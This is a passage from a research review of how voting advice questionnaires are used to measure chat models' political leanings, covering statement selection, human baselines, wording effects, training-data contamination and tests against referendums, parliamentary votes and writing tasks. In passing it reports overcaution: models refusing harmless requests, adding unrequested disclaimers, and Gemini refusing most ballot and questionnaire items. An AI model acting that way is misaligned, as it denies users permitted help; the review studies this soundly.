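The best evidence on how much the selection of statements matters comes from the same Belgian site. Before the 2007 election, political scientists from four universities prepared a shortlist of 50 statements, balanced by issue and direction, and the parties answered all of them. A polling company then put the statements to a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians. The site used 36 of the 50 statements, one of 937 billion possible combinations. Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 of these combinations at random and, for each one, worked out which party came first for each of the 1,000 people.

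| Party or alliance | Votes, 2004 and 2007 | Average share of advice | Lowest and highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP.A-Spirit (socialist) | 19.7%, 16.3% | 39.2% | not stated |
| CD&V-N-VA (Christian democratic) | 26.1%, 29.6% | 16.0% | 5%, 32% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 24.2%, 19.0% | 12.5% | 4%, 26% |
| VLD-Vivant (liberal) | 19.8%, 18.8% | 6.8% | 0.3%, 23% |
| Groen! (green) | 7.6%, 6.3% | 3.8% | not stated |

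Depending on which statements were selected, the Christian democrats could thus be the best match for one person in twenty or for nearly one in three, although the people, their opinions and the party's positions stayed the same. Those figures are the extremes of half a million draws. The standard deviation was 4.1 points, so about 95% of the selections made the party the best match for between 8% and 24% of people. For the socialists, the corresponding range was roughly 25% to 53%. Even an unfavourable selection usually matched them with a larger share of people than their share of the vote.

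The experiment probably understates the effect of selection. Two sets of 36 statements drawn from the same 50 share about 26, whereas two teams writing their own statements from scratch might share only a few. Walgrave and colleagues also point out that another shortlist could favour different parties.

Results from the Netherlands suggest how large the differences can be in practice. In 2002, StemWijzer matched 11% of its users with the Christian democratic CDA. Less than a year later the share was 3%, and in 2006 it was 15%. Different people used the site each time, but researchers avoided this problem in 2006 by looking at citizens who had used both StemWijzer and its competitor Kieskompas. StemWijzer matched 28% of them with the Socialist Party, while Kieskompas matched 12%, and only 43% got the same advice from both sites. Part of this disagreement comes from the sites' different scoring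 rules.

### What people score on the same statements

The 1,000 Belgians were a random sample, weighted to match how people had voted in 2004, yet the test placed 39.2% of them closest to the socialists, about twice the party's share of the vote. We shouldn't expect the two figures to be equal, because people also vote for reasons besides policy, such as habit, trust in a leader or a party's chances of governing. But a chat model that came out closest to the socialists on this test would have had the most common result among ordinary citizens. Calling it left-wing on that basis would mean calling a large part of the Flemish public left-wing too.

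A model's closeness to a party of the left therefore means little without a human baseline, the scores that a sample of people obtains on the same statements with the same scoring rule. If *s* is the model's agreement with a party, and *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of people's agreement with it, then

*z* = (*s* − *m*) / *d*

gives the model's distance from the average person. Suppose that a model agrees 80% with the Greens and that people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. If people average 50%, the model is 2.5 standard deviations above them, closer to the Greens than nearly everyone. If they average 68%, it is 1 standard deviation above them, like many people one meets.

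The Belgian figures cannot serve as *m*, because they count first places, while most studies of models report average agreement. With 36 statements, one answer changes agreement by 2.8 percentage points. If every citizen agreed 63% with the socialists and 60% with the Christian democrats, the socialists would get every first place, although the public was almost equally close to both parties. A party that often stands alone may also do well on first places but badly on average agreement, since it attracts the few people who share its views and loses agreement with everyone else.

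The closest thing to a baseline for Wahl-O-Mat is in *Analysis of the 2021 Bundestag elections* (Tangian, 2022). Wahl-O-Mat publishes no statistics on users' answers, so Tangian collected opinion polls on the subjects of the 38 statements and compared them with the answers of 39 parties. One resulting index, "popularity", is the average percentage of the population that a party represents. The paper doesn't use it this way, but popularity is also the average agreement that a random citizen with a yes-or-no opinion on each statement would have with the party. If 60% of people share a party's view on one statement and 40% on another, their agreement with the party averages 50%.

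The second index, "universality", is how often a party sides with the majority. The SPD came fourth of the 39 parties, with an average of 65% over the two indices. If we assume that public opinion divides two to one on every statement, we can estimate the first index from this average. The SPD would then side with the majority 72.5% of the time, and the average citizen would agree with it on 57.5% of the statements. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same 38 statements and found 64.5% agreement with the SPD. On this assumption, ChatGPT's agreement with the party was only 7 points higher than the average citizen's, a difference of two or three statements.

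This calculation is rough because the polls used their own wording and came from different years, and because Hartmann and colleagues' scores gave credit for neutral answers. It also doesn't show how the public compares with ChatGPT on the Greens and the AfD, where the model's lean was clearer. Still, it suggests that some of what looks like a model's lean is agreement with popular policies.

Such a baseline applies only to the edition it was calculated for. Between 2017 and 2021, the SPD rose from 22nd to 4th place on Tangian's measure, and its average rose from 52% to 65%. Tangian concludes that German politicians had become more responsive to the public. But the statements had also changed, and the Belgian simulation shows that a new selection of statements can change the results on its own. *Analysis of the 2025 Bundestag elections. Part 2 of 4*, by the same researcher (spelled Tanguiane),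 repeats the analysis for the 29 parties and 38 statements of 2025. Researchers could use its results to check the three tests of chat models on that questionnaire.

Louwerse and Rosema used real users' answers to StemWijzer, and Berdoz and colleagues used real users' answers to Smartvote. In the Swiss results, unlike the Belgian ones, the Social Democrats' share of Smartvote's recommendations was smaller under every formula than their share of users' preferences. The comparison is inexact because Smartvote recommends individual candidates, but it is a reason not to assume that every questionnaire favours the left.

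People who use these sites are more often male, highly educated and interested in politics than the average citizen, so their answers need weighting before they can represent a population. Thomeczek (2026), in *Are Single-Party Voting Advice Applications Useful?*, tested weighting on a difficult case, a site about a single German party, the BSW, with more than 50,000 users. AfD voters made up 5.5% of its sample but 19.8% of a random sample. After weighting, the two samples mostly agreed on which characteristics and opinions go with support for the BSW, but the site's data tended to exaggerate these effects. Using such data as a baseline is more demanding, because the averages themselves must be accurate. The Belgian universities' method of surveying 1,000 randomly chosen people on the exact statements would avoid the problem.

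### When "disagree" has two opposite meanings

In 2002, StemWijzer asked its users whether "criminals who are repeated offenders should be punished more heavily." Van Camp and colleagues use this statement to illustrate a common fault, which is that people can disagree with it for different reasons. A voter who thinks current sentences are about right will disagree, and so will a voter who thinks they are much too harsh. StemWijzer counts these two voters as fully agreeing with each other and with any party that disagreed for either reason. When a chat model disagrees, a researcher can't tell whether its answer favors current sentences or lighter ones. Yet a study of political leaning might count the answer as left-wing either way.

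Van Camp and colleagues found such quantitative wording ("more", "less", "heavier") in 19% of the statements, with shares of 27% for StemWijzer, 15% for Wahl-O-Mat and 11% for Smartvote. They also found that 17% of all statements were double-barrelled, meaning that they asked two things at once or combined a policy with an argument for it. In 2011, for example, Smartvote asked in a single question whether Switzerland should legalise both hard and soft drugs. Someone who would legalise only cannabis could not answer accurately. The coding was strict, and some of the double-barrelled statements merely included background information, but all 26 questionnaires contained at least one.

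Questionnaires also rarely make respondents choose between policies that conflict. *Voting wiser* (Van de Pol, 2016) cites complaints that voting advice sites let users support both higher spending and lower taxes, including a Dutch headline about "too much free beer" in StemWijzer. One Dutch site, the Political Balance Scale, makes users choose between policy programmes for this reason. Ceron and colleagues found that their models favoured both an expanded welfare state and restrained public spending. Each answer is reasonable on its own, and the models may have given both partly because no statement required them to choose.

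Small changes in presentation can alter people's answers too. In an American survey from the 1940s, 54% of respondents wanted to forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% said no when the question was whether to allow them. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, looked for similar effects on a real voting advice site during the 2014 local elections in Utrecht. They showed 31,112 users positive or negative versions of 16 statements. For example, one version of a statement said the city should allow the most polluting cars into the centre, and the other said it should ban them.

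On average, users were only slightly more favourable to the thing in question when the statement was negative, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale for pairs such as "allow" and "ban", and by 0.02 points for statements with "not". The effect on a single statement could be much larger, in either direction. For pairs like "allow" and "ban", the researchers estimate that it would lie between −0.59 and 0.69 points for 80% of statements. The effect was also larger among people with less education and less interest in politics. A few changes of this size could alter which of two similar parties comes first.

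The same Utrecht site varied the short header above 17 statements. For example, a proposal to raise parking charges appeared with no header, under "Nature and environment", or under "Transportation". The researchers classed the first of these headers as left-wing and the second as right-wing. *Issue framing in online voting advice applications* (Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 27,404 users. Both kinds of header moved the less politically sophisticated users to the left and hardly affected the others' answers. The researchers had expected right-wing headers to move people to the right. They suspect that a header such as "Finance" can also remind people of public money for those in need.

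Van de Pol's earlier thesis describes the header effect differently, as a modest push in the direction of the header that affected interested and uninterested users alike. The later figures show slightly more right-wing answers under right-wing headers than under left-wing ones, but the difference is less than 0.02 points. The evidence that headers affect answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular direction. Researchers who copy statements from a website into a prompt should report whether they also copied the headers.

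### Statements that assume a time, a place and a voter

Everyone in these experiments was a voter in the election the statements were about. Chat models don't vote, and this could affect their answers in several ways, most of which are still conjecture.

A statement may make sense only in one country at one time. StemWijzer's 2002 edition included the sentence "Euthanasia should once again become fully punishable," which is clear only to readers who know that the Netherlands had just changed its law. A model given the sentence in English, with no country named, may answer as if it referred to a place where euthanasia was never legal. The German proposal for a minimum wage of 15 euros by 2026 was a demand for the near future in February 2025. In December 2026, with the deadline almost past, a supporter of the wage could reasonably reject the sentence. A researcher could measure how much this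 context affects answers by adding "Germany, February 2025" to half of the prompts.

The meaning of a statement with "more" or "less" depends on current policy. A model's answer may reflect the law as it stood when its training data ended, an older version, or no particular country's law. People have this difficulty too. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports that voters frequently struggle to understand the statements and often make little effort to find out more. In interviews described by Garzia and colleagues, local Dutch politicians broadly supported adding explanations of current policy to the sites. Including the same explanations in a prompt would show whether a model's "disagree" was a judgement on current policy or a guess about what that policy is.

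A model also has no personal stake in the policies it is asked about. Tenants and landlords have different reasons to care about a rent cap, and a questionnaire partly measures how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Having no stake might make a model more likely to support policies that sound generous, since it won't have to pay for them. It might also make no difference, because the model learned from text written by people who did have something at stake. There is no clear evidence for either possibility.

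Researchers have partly tested the effect of translation. In the German studies, changing the language had a clearer effect on how often models answered "neutral" than on which side they took. But a translated prompt is in another language and may also have a slightly different meaning. Translating the English version back into German would separate these effects, because any difference between the answers to the retranslated and original German statements would come from the wording.

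### Published party answers in the training data

Wahl-O-Mat and similar sites publish each party's answer to each statement, often with a justification. Models learn from large amounts of web text, so a model's training data may include the parties' answers to the questionnaire a researcher gives it. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a familiar problem with exam-style tests, where a model can score well by recalling the solutions. A similar concern applies to referendum questions whose results are public.

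Contamination would work differently here because the questionnaire has no correct answers. Memorising every party's answers would not by itself make a model repeat the Greens' answers rather than the AfD's. Such a model would score as left-wing only if left-wing parties' answers and justifications appeared more often in its training data, or if tuning had taught it to favour them. Llama 2's better knowledge of green parties in Chalkidis and Brandl's study fits the first explanation, though those parties' positions may just be clearer.

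GPT-3.5 was trained years before the parties answered the Wahl-O-Mat for the February 2025 election, so it could not have memorised those answers. In Kurtulus and Kruspe's test on that questionnaire, it still matched the Greens far better than the AfD. It could have known the parties' long-standing positions from manifestos and news reports, as any informed respondent would.

The training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include the 2025 answers, so a researcher comparing the model with GPT-3.5 would need to check whether it does. The researcher could give the model a statement and a party's name and ask for the party's justification word for word. The researcher could also compare the model's scores on a questionnaire published after its training with its scores on older ones. This second method needs several new questionnaires, because scores on a single new set of 38 statements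 could differ for reasons unrelated to the training data.

### Whether a statement measures the same thing in models

People who support a wealth tax also tend to support a higher minimum wage, so a researcher who knows one answer can guess the other. Questionnaires rely on such connections when they reduce dozens of answers to a position on the left or the right. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that a question must work in the same way in each group being compared. Respondents with the same underlying attitude, θ, must have the same probability of agreeing, whichever group they belong to:

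P(agree | θ, person) = P(agree | θ, model).

In an invented example, let θ be a respondent's general attitude to economic policy, from −1 (right) to 1 (left), and suppose that a person supports a wealth tax with probability 0.5 + 0.4θ. A person in the centre then supports it half of the time. Suppose that for chat models the probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ, because their training favours answers that sound considerate, whatever their general attitude. A model in the centre then supports the tax 70% of the time, and a researcher who used the formula for people would place it at 0.5, halfway to the left end of the scale. The same formula would place a model at the far right at 0.25 and one at the far left at 0.75. All models would look moderately left-wing, and the differences between them would shrink to a quarter of their true size.

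Researchers usually test for invariance by comparing how the answers to different questions are related in each group. This typically requires hundreds of separate respondents. Thirty replies from one model don't count as thirty respondents, and models that share a developer or training data are not fully separate either. Barmettler's 66 models on Smartvote come closer, but would still be a small sample for a questionnaire of up to 75 questions.

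Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that these statements measure the same attitudes in models as in people. The larger models that Ceron and colleagues tested supported both environmental protection and law and order, positions that European parties of the left and right usually divide between them. The answers alone don't show why. The models may have held this mixture of views, as some people do, or a statement about tougher criminal sentences may measure an attitude to authority in people but something else in a model, such as a preference for rules and safety.

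Invariance is not guaranteed among humans either. In Berdoz and colleagues' analysis of Smartvote, answers to the same questions were less closely connected among voters than among candidates, so we can't assume that a map built from politicians' answers will suit a chat model. Comparing answers to single statements avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on an underlying attitude, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the model and the party gave the same answers.

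### The case for using the statements anyway

The statements also have strengths. Van Camp and colleagues rated their concreteness from 1 (vague) to 3 (very concrete), and the average was 2.51. A proposal to close all nuclear power stations by a given year gives a model much less room for a safe answer than a sentence about tackling pollution. The Political Compass Test, which includes a statement about astrology, is less concrete. The parties' positions are also real, and the parties supplied many of them.

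Some of the faults result from the statements' concreteness, which is also a strength. A concrete proposal includes an amount, a date or a condition, and a questionnaire writer who puts all of these into one sentence may produce a double-barrelled or quantitative statement. Splitting it into several would make the questionnaire too long for most voters. Fatigue isn't a problem with chat models, so researchers could split the statements for their own tests, but then they couldn't use the parties' published answers, which apply only to the original wording.

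The makers of StemWijzer reply to methodologists that their site is an educational tool with no scientific design or purpose, and that critics shouldn't judge it as science. Van Camp and colleagues answer that a tool with millions of users just before an election needs rigorous methods whatever its purpose. Both positions are reasonable for a site that voters use. But a researcher who uses the questionnaire to measure something can't rely on the educational defence, and has to show that the questionnaire measures it.

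Van de Pol suggests that voters should treat these sites as short summaries of party manifestos rather than as voting advice. The same approach would suit studies of chat models, which could list the statements on which a model sided with each party, in their original wording. Readers could then see, for example, that a "left-wing" answer opposed heavier punishment for repeat offenders, and decide for themselves how much it means.

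## Whether a questionnaire score predicts what a model does elsewhere

Researchers have tested whether the left lean found with questionnaires carries over when chat models vote on bills, write texts or advise voters. Some results also lean left, some point to the centre, and one model recommended the far right more often than a standard matching formula did.

### Convergent, predictive and ecological validity

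A questionnaire can have one kind of validity and lack another. Convergent validity means that two instruments meant to measure the same thing give matching results. Suppose a researcher ranks 20 models from left to right by their Wahl-O-Mat answers and again by how they vote on bills. If the two rankings are unrelated, at least one instrument does not measure a general political leaning.

A questionnaire has predictive validity if its scores predict how a model behaves on other tasks. For example, if model A scores further left than model B, A's summaries of the same news stories should favour the left more than B's do. If they don't, the questionnaire fails this test, even if both models answer it consistently.

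A test has ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which people use the model, and one-word tests do not. To check for it, a researcher can replace the statements with messages that real users might send and see whether the lean remains. Röttger and colleagues did something similar when they asked for essays, and about a third of the answers reversed. An artificial test can still predict well, just as an eye chart is a fair guide to whether someone can read a road sign.

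Evidence from outside politics suggests that consistent questionnaire answers can be a very poor guide to behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about the habits of chat models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five highly reliable traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

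The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less cautious than average, while people rated it as much more cautious. Only wordiness had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and that estimate was uncertain. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of judging models, so the raters were not just guessing.

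The gap between answers and behavior may be smaller for political questionnaires than for questions about a model's own habits, such as whether it adds disclaimers. A model may have no means of observing its habits, but its reply when asked for a position on the minimum wage is already a small sample of how it answers political questions.

### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 Swiss referendums

Barmettler tested convergent validity by giving models a questionnaire and then real ballots. In the first part, 66 models answered 67 of the 75 Smartvote questions from 2023, in German and with arguments for and against each proposal. Barmettler used squared distance to compare their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament.

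In the second part, Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 proposals that the Swiss had decided by referendum between March 2021 and March 2026, then compared the votes with the parties' official recommendations. In the main version, the models read only the short summary from the government's information booklet, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the proposals in this version, so the comparison between questionnaire and ballots includes only eight models.

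To measure the lean, Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation (ρ) between a party's place in that order and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right, and 1 means it rises with every step.

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 4 | 2 |
| Mean ρ for the eight models | −0.77 | 0.34 |
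| Models with a statistically significant ρ | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with The Centre | 4 points | −22 points |

On Smartvote, agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points, while agreement with the liberal FDP fell by only 6.

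A model's position on a map of the Smartvote answers also did not predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or to the right (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence against a relationship, because with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, and the study could easily have missed a fairly strong one. The models also differed very little on Smartvote. Leading models agreed with one another 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party. A questionnaire on which all the models score nearly the same can't predict much about the differences between them. The change in the average is better evidence, because ρ rose for all eight models.

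### Whether the lean vanished or the test changed

Barmettler favours the explanation that models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific bill with costs. But Smartvote's questions are specific too, and one proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Each model also voted the same way on 81% to 96% of the proposals whether it read the short summary, a longer description or the whole booklet with the arguments from both sides. If trade-offs moved the models to the centre, more detail about them should have changed more votes.

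The number of answer options also fell from four to two. In principle, this can reverse the direction of agreement, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower agreement in general. Suppose a model answers "rather no" (25) to two questions. Party A answers "rather yes" (75) to both, while party B answers "no" (0) to one and "yes" (100) to the other. Measured by squared distance, the model agrees 75% with A and 69% with B. If the only options are yes and no, it agrees 0% with A and 50% with B.

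In this example, however, the party with firm answers gains. The Centre tends to give mild answers, which squared distance favours, so the change of scale should have hurt it, but the Centre did better. Reducing the models' and politicians' Smartvote answers to yes and no and recalculating ρ would settle the question without new data.

The small number of ballot proposals is a bigger problem than the small number of models. All eight models moved in the same direction, which gives p = 0.008, the lowest value the test can produce with eight models. But the p-value accounts only for chance differences between models, and all of them voted on the same 48 proposals. If these happened to include many on which the Social Democrats wanted more than most people would accept, every model would have moved in the same direction. The proposals also concerned different policies from the questionnaire.

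A preference for the status quo explains the shift in two of the models well. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83%. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes vote was progressive and 94% of those where it was conservative. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything moves away from them without moving to the right. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a preference for the status quo explains less of their shift.

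Mistral's tendency to vote no also depended on the language. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, while in Romansh it refused to answer 42% and voted yes on 82% of the rest. It voted the same way in all four national languages on only half of the proposals, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. A single political position would therefore misdescribe Mistral, whichever test it came from.

Recall is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 proposals (97.9%), and newspapers had reported most or all of those results before its training ended. A model that repeated every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party had been on the winning side. If the centre parties won most often, which is plausible because they usually belong to the majority in Switzerland, recall alone would produce a peak in the centre. So would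 a good sense of what most Swiss voters accept. Barmettler argues that even perfect recall would not explain the move to the centre, but this argument mistakenly assumes that knowing a result does not determine which party's recommendation a vote matches.

Barmettler also checked whether models matched fewer results in referendums held after their release, and found no significant drop. The two models with detailed figures, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, had only eight such votes each. Command A's match rate fell from 80% to 75% and Llama's from 75% to 62.5%. GPT-5.4 is too recent for this check to be very informative. Other models scored lower, down to 60.4% for Grok, so recall alone cannot explain the answers of all of them.

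The study therefore gives good evidence that a left-wing Smartvote profile did not carry over to these ballots, but much weaker evidence that the models' lean disappears when they make concrete decisions.

### Motions in three parliaments

Another study had models vote on real parliamentary motions and found that they leaned left. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They told each model to vote for or against every motion, with abstention allowed only on the Spanish ones, and compared the models' votes with those of the parties.

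In all three countries, the models agreed most with parties of the left. In the Netherlands, these included the Socialist Party and the joint list of the greens and Labour, and the models agreed least with the far-right PVV and FvD. In Norway, they agreed least with the Conservatives and the right-wing populist Progress Party, and in Spain with the conservative PP and the far-right Vox. Rewording the instruction changed some votes, especially those of small models, but not the overall pattern. The size of the collections is an advantage over a questionnaire, because nobody had to choose 38 statements to represent all of politics.

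The same votes looked more centrist when Chen and colleagues placed the models on a map of party positions. They used a regression to learn how parties' voting records relate to their positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on scales from 0 to 10. Applied to the models, the regression gave economic positions of roughly 4 to 6 in the Netherlands and cultural positions of 5 to 6, near the middle of both scales. Inconsistent voting may have contributed to this, because the regression will tend to place a model near the average party if some of its votes follow no pattern.

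Several differences between the two studies could reconcile their results.

The simplest explanation is a habit of voting yes or no. In Ceron and colleagues' simulation, a respondent who agreed with everything matched left-wing and centrist parties best. If the models in Chen and colleagues' study tended to approve motions, and left-wing parties did too, part of their agreement would likewise have nothing to do with policy. In Barmettler's study, Grok and Mistral tended to vote no. Running the same simulation on each parliament's votes would show how much such habits affect the results.

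The texts also differed. Chen and colleagues removed the considerations that introduce each motion, because these are often written to persuade, and kept only the clauses that call for action. The remaining text is more like a questionnaire statement than the official summary of a bill. A model is also much less likely to have memorized one of 10,584 Norwegian motions than the result of a national referendum, which may well appear many times in its training data.

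Finally, Chen and colleagues tested older and mostly small models, such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Barmettler tested models that were among the best available in early 2026. To find out which of these differences matters, a researcher would have to run both tests on the same current models and include a reversed version of each proposal, worded to keep the law as it is.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model's support for a motion depends on which party is said to have proposed it, which an ordinary questionnaire cannot detect. They repeated each motion with the name of a party that had supposedly proposed it. Support often fell when the named party was conservative or far-right, most consistently for GPT-4o mini, although the text of the motion was the same. However, parliamentary votes show what parties want less directly than their answers to a VAA do.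 A governing party may vote against a motion it likes because of a coalition agreement, whereas in Wahl-O-Mat it gives its own position.

### Requests for texts, information and opinions

*IssueBench* (2025) tests chat models on writing requests, which are more common than requests to vote on a bill. The researchers took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing tasks from collections of real conversations. They worded each issue in three ways and combined each wording with every template, which gave 2.49 million prompts for testing eight models. They define issue bias as a model's consistent tendency to express the same stance on an issue, so one slanted essay is not enough to show it.

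Templates can introduce their own slant, because the phrase that names the issue has to fit grammatically into every template. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. The prompts covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. In each, an imaginary user who was either neutral or on one side asked for a text, information or an opinion. Three people who saw the different kinds of prompt side by side ranked the model-written ones as about as realistic as real ones, and the templated ones as less realistic.

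Three other models then judged GPT-5.4 mini's replies on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. When the user was supposed to be neutral, the replies leaned an average of 0.48 points from the middle with templated prompts and 0.07 with model-written ones. The gap was especially large on climate change, where replies to requests for information leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action with templated prompts and 0.39 with model-written ones. Chalkidis attributes this to the inserted phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which GPT-5.4 mini seems to have treated as assuming that the problem was serious.

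When given realistic, neutral requests, this model showed almost none of the lean that questionnaires would lead us to expect. The averages may understate it, since replies slanted in opposite directions cancel out. Chalkidis did not give the model a questionnaire, so the study can't show how well a score would have predicted the replies.

Replies showed a political lean more clearly when the user took a side. Model-written requests for information that assumed a favourable view of immigration moved the reply 0.78 points in that direction, while requests that assumed a restrictive view hardly moved it. Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse with multiple-choice questions, where models moved much further for a conservative asker. The two experiments used different models and cues, but the contrast suggests that sycophancy on a questionnaire may not look the same in conversation.

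When the user asked for a one-sided text, GPT-5.4 mini usually wrote one for whichever side the user chose. Such a text mainly shows that the model follows instructions, and it may be weaker evidence of the model's own position than a plain "agree" or "disagree". These prompts also don't allow a comparison with parties, because no party has answered them. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which combined Political Compass scores with practical tasks, cautions that its results don't establish a simple link between a model's coordinates and harm in use.

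### Advice to voters

In voting advice, a model can favour a party for reasons that have little to do with its own answers to political statements. The 6,022 German voters whom Gemini 3 Flash advised in Atkinson and Saproza's experiment had given their views on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy. The data also included how important each issue was to each person and which party the person had voted for. The vote could have influenced the advice, although the prompt asked Gemini to base it on the issues and their importance. The formula that served as the comparison was

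match = −Σ *w*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ|,

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢ is the party's position according to experts, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter. The party with the value closest to zero is the best match.

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with the 19% whom the formula matched with that party, and the Left to less than 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and Gemini recommended the SPD to most of those whom the formula had matched with the Left. Gemini therefore usually picked a party on the voter's side of the political divide, but often not the one the formula had chosen.

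Neither a left-wing nor a right-wing bias would explain both errors. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have used a directional rule, which favours parties with strong positions. That would explain the AfD's share, but it should also have sent more left-wing voters to the Left. Their other suggestion, that Gemini favours parties that appear more often in its training data, fits both errors better. Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts.

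Knowing Gemini 3 Flash's own political position would not have helped much in predicting this. A questionnaire measures which policies a model supports, while good advice depends on knowing the parties and matching them to someone else's views. The model's position was also unknown, because Barmettler had to exclude it from the Smartvote results after it refused to answer 25.4% of the questions.

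The formula is a standard of comparison rather than the correct answer, and three issues cover only a small part of politics. Gemini also read the voters' data in tables of 20 people at a time, which is not how anyone would ask for advice. Even so, in just over half of the cases it chose a party closer to the person's views than the one they had voted for, and in about 12% it chose one further away. A test of advice does not measure the opinions a questionnaire asks for directly, such as what Gemini would say if a voter asked whether the minimum wage should rise.

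### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers test whether a model treats opposing requests alike. Anthropic has published results for its models since February 2025, using a method it calls Paired Prompts. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and another to argue that the law weakens it. A grading model compares how detailed and engaged the two replies are. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the evaluation also covers how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses. The article quotes Anthropic's admission that political bias has no agreed definition.

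*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports Anthropic's even-handedness scores from November 2025: 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, in which Llama 4's result changed the most. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful but had not done what the user asked.

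*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used Anthropic's public prompts on models from 2026 and added two measures of its own, which use different pairs of topics. Sentiment consistency is higher when the model uses similar rhetoric and framing for both sides. Helpfulness consistency is higher when the model gives direct and substantial help. Both are averages of three-point ratings, so a score of 38% does not mean that 62% of the replies were biased.

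| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's prompts) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5's results show that a model can do well on one measure of fairness and poorly on another. In the study's main example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of the harms of Christianity when asked for an attack on it, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique. The designers of any paired test have to judge whether two such requests are equivalent, much as the makers of the Political Compass Test decide which answers are left-wing.

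The last two rows are the most relevant to questionnaires. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by rewarding it for treating opposing political topics consistently, and its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. They also asked it to choose between American policy proposals before and after this training. Its choices became somewhat more centrist but stayed in the same range. So a developer can make a model handle opposing requests much more evenly without much changing which policies it picks.

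For the same reason, a paired test can miss a preference that a questionnaire would detect. A model could write equally good essays for and against a 15-euro minimum wage, score 100% on the test, and still support the wage every time someone asked for its opinion.

OpenAI also uses prompts with different slants, but it scores each reply separately rather than comparing pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents the test as a way to make the company's principle of objectivity measurable. The Decoder reports that the test uses about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, with wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. A grading model checks each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's rhetoric, expressing a political opinion as its own, covering the sides unequally and refusing without good reason.

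GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than GPT-4o and o3 by this measure, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. Emotionally charged prompts caused most of the remaining bias, and strongly liberal prompts caused more than strongly conservative ones.

OpenAI's test counts a personal political opinion as a fault whichever side it favours. A low score shows that a model seldom offers opinions, but not which opinions it would give if a user insisted. This matters because Timoneda found that GPT-5.5, a later model, nearly always gave a view on abortion when pressed. A questionnaire would at least record which side that view favoured.

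### Neutrality as equal approval

All these tests use a model to judge fairness. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people instead. They collected 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts and had five models answer them. They also had GPT-5.4 write three more replies to each question, one for each side and one that presented both. Each of 7,434 Americans stated their position on four issues and rated one reply on each issue, without knowing which model had written it.

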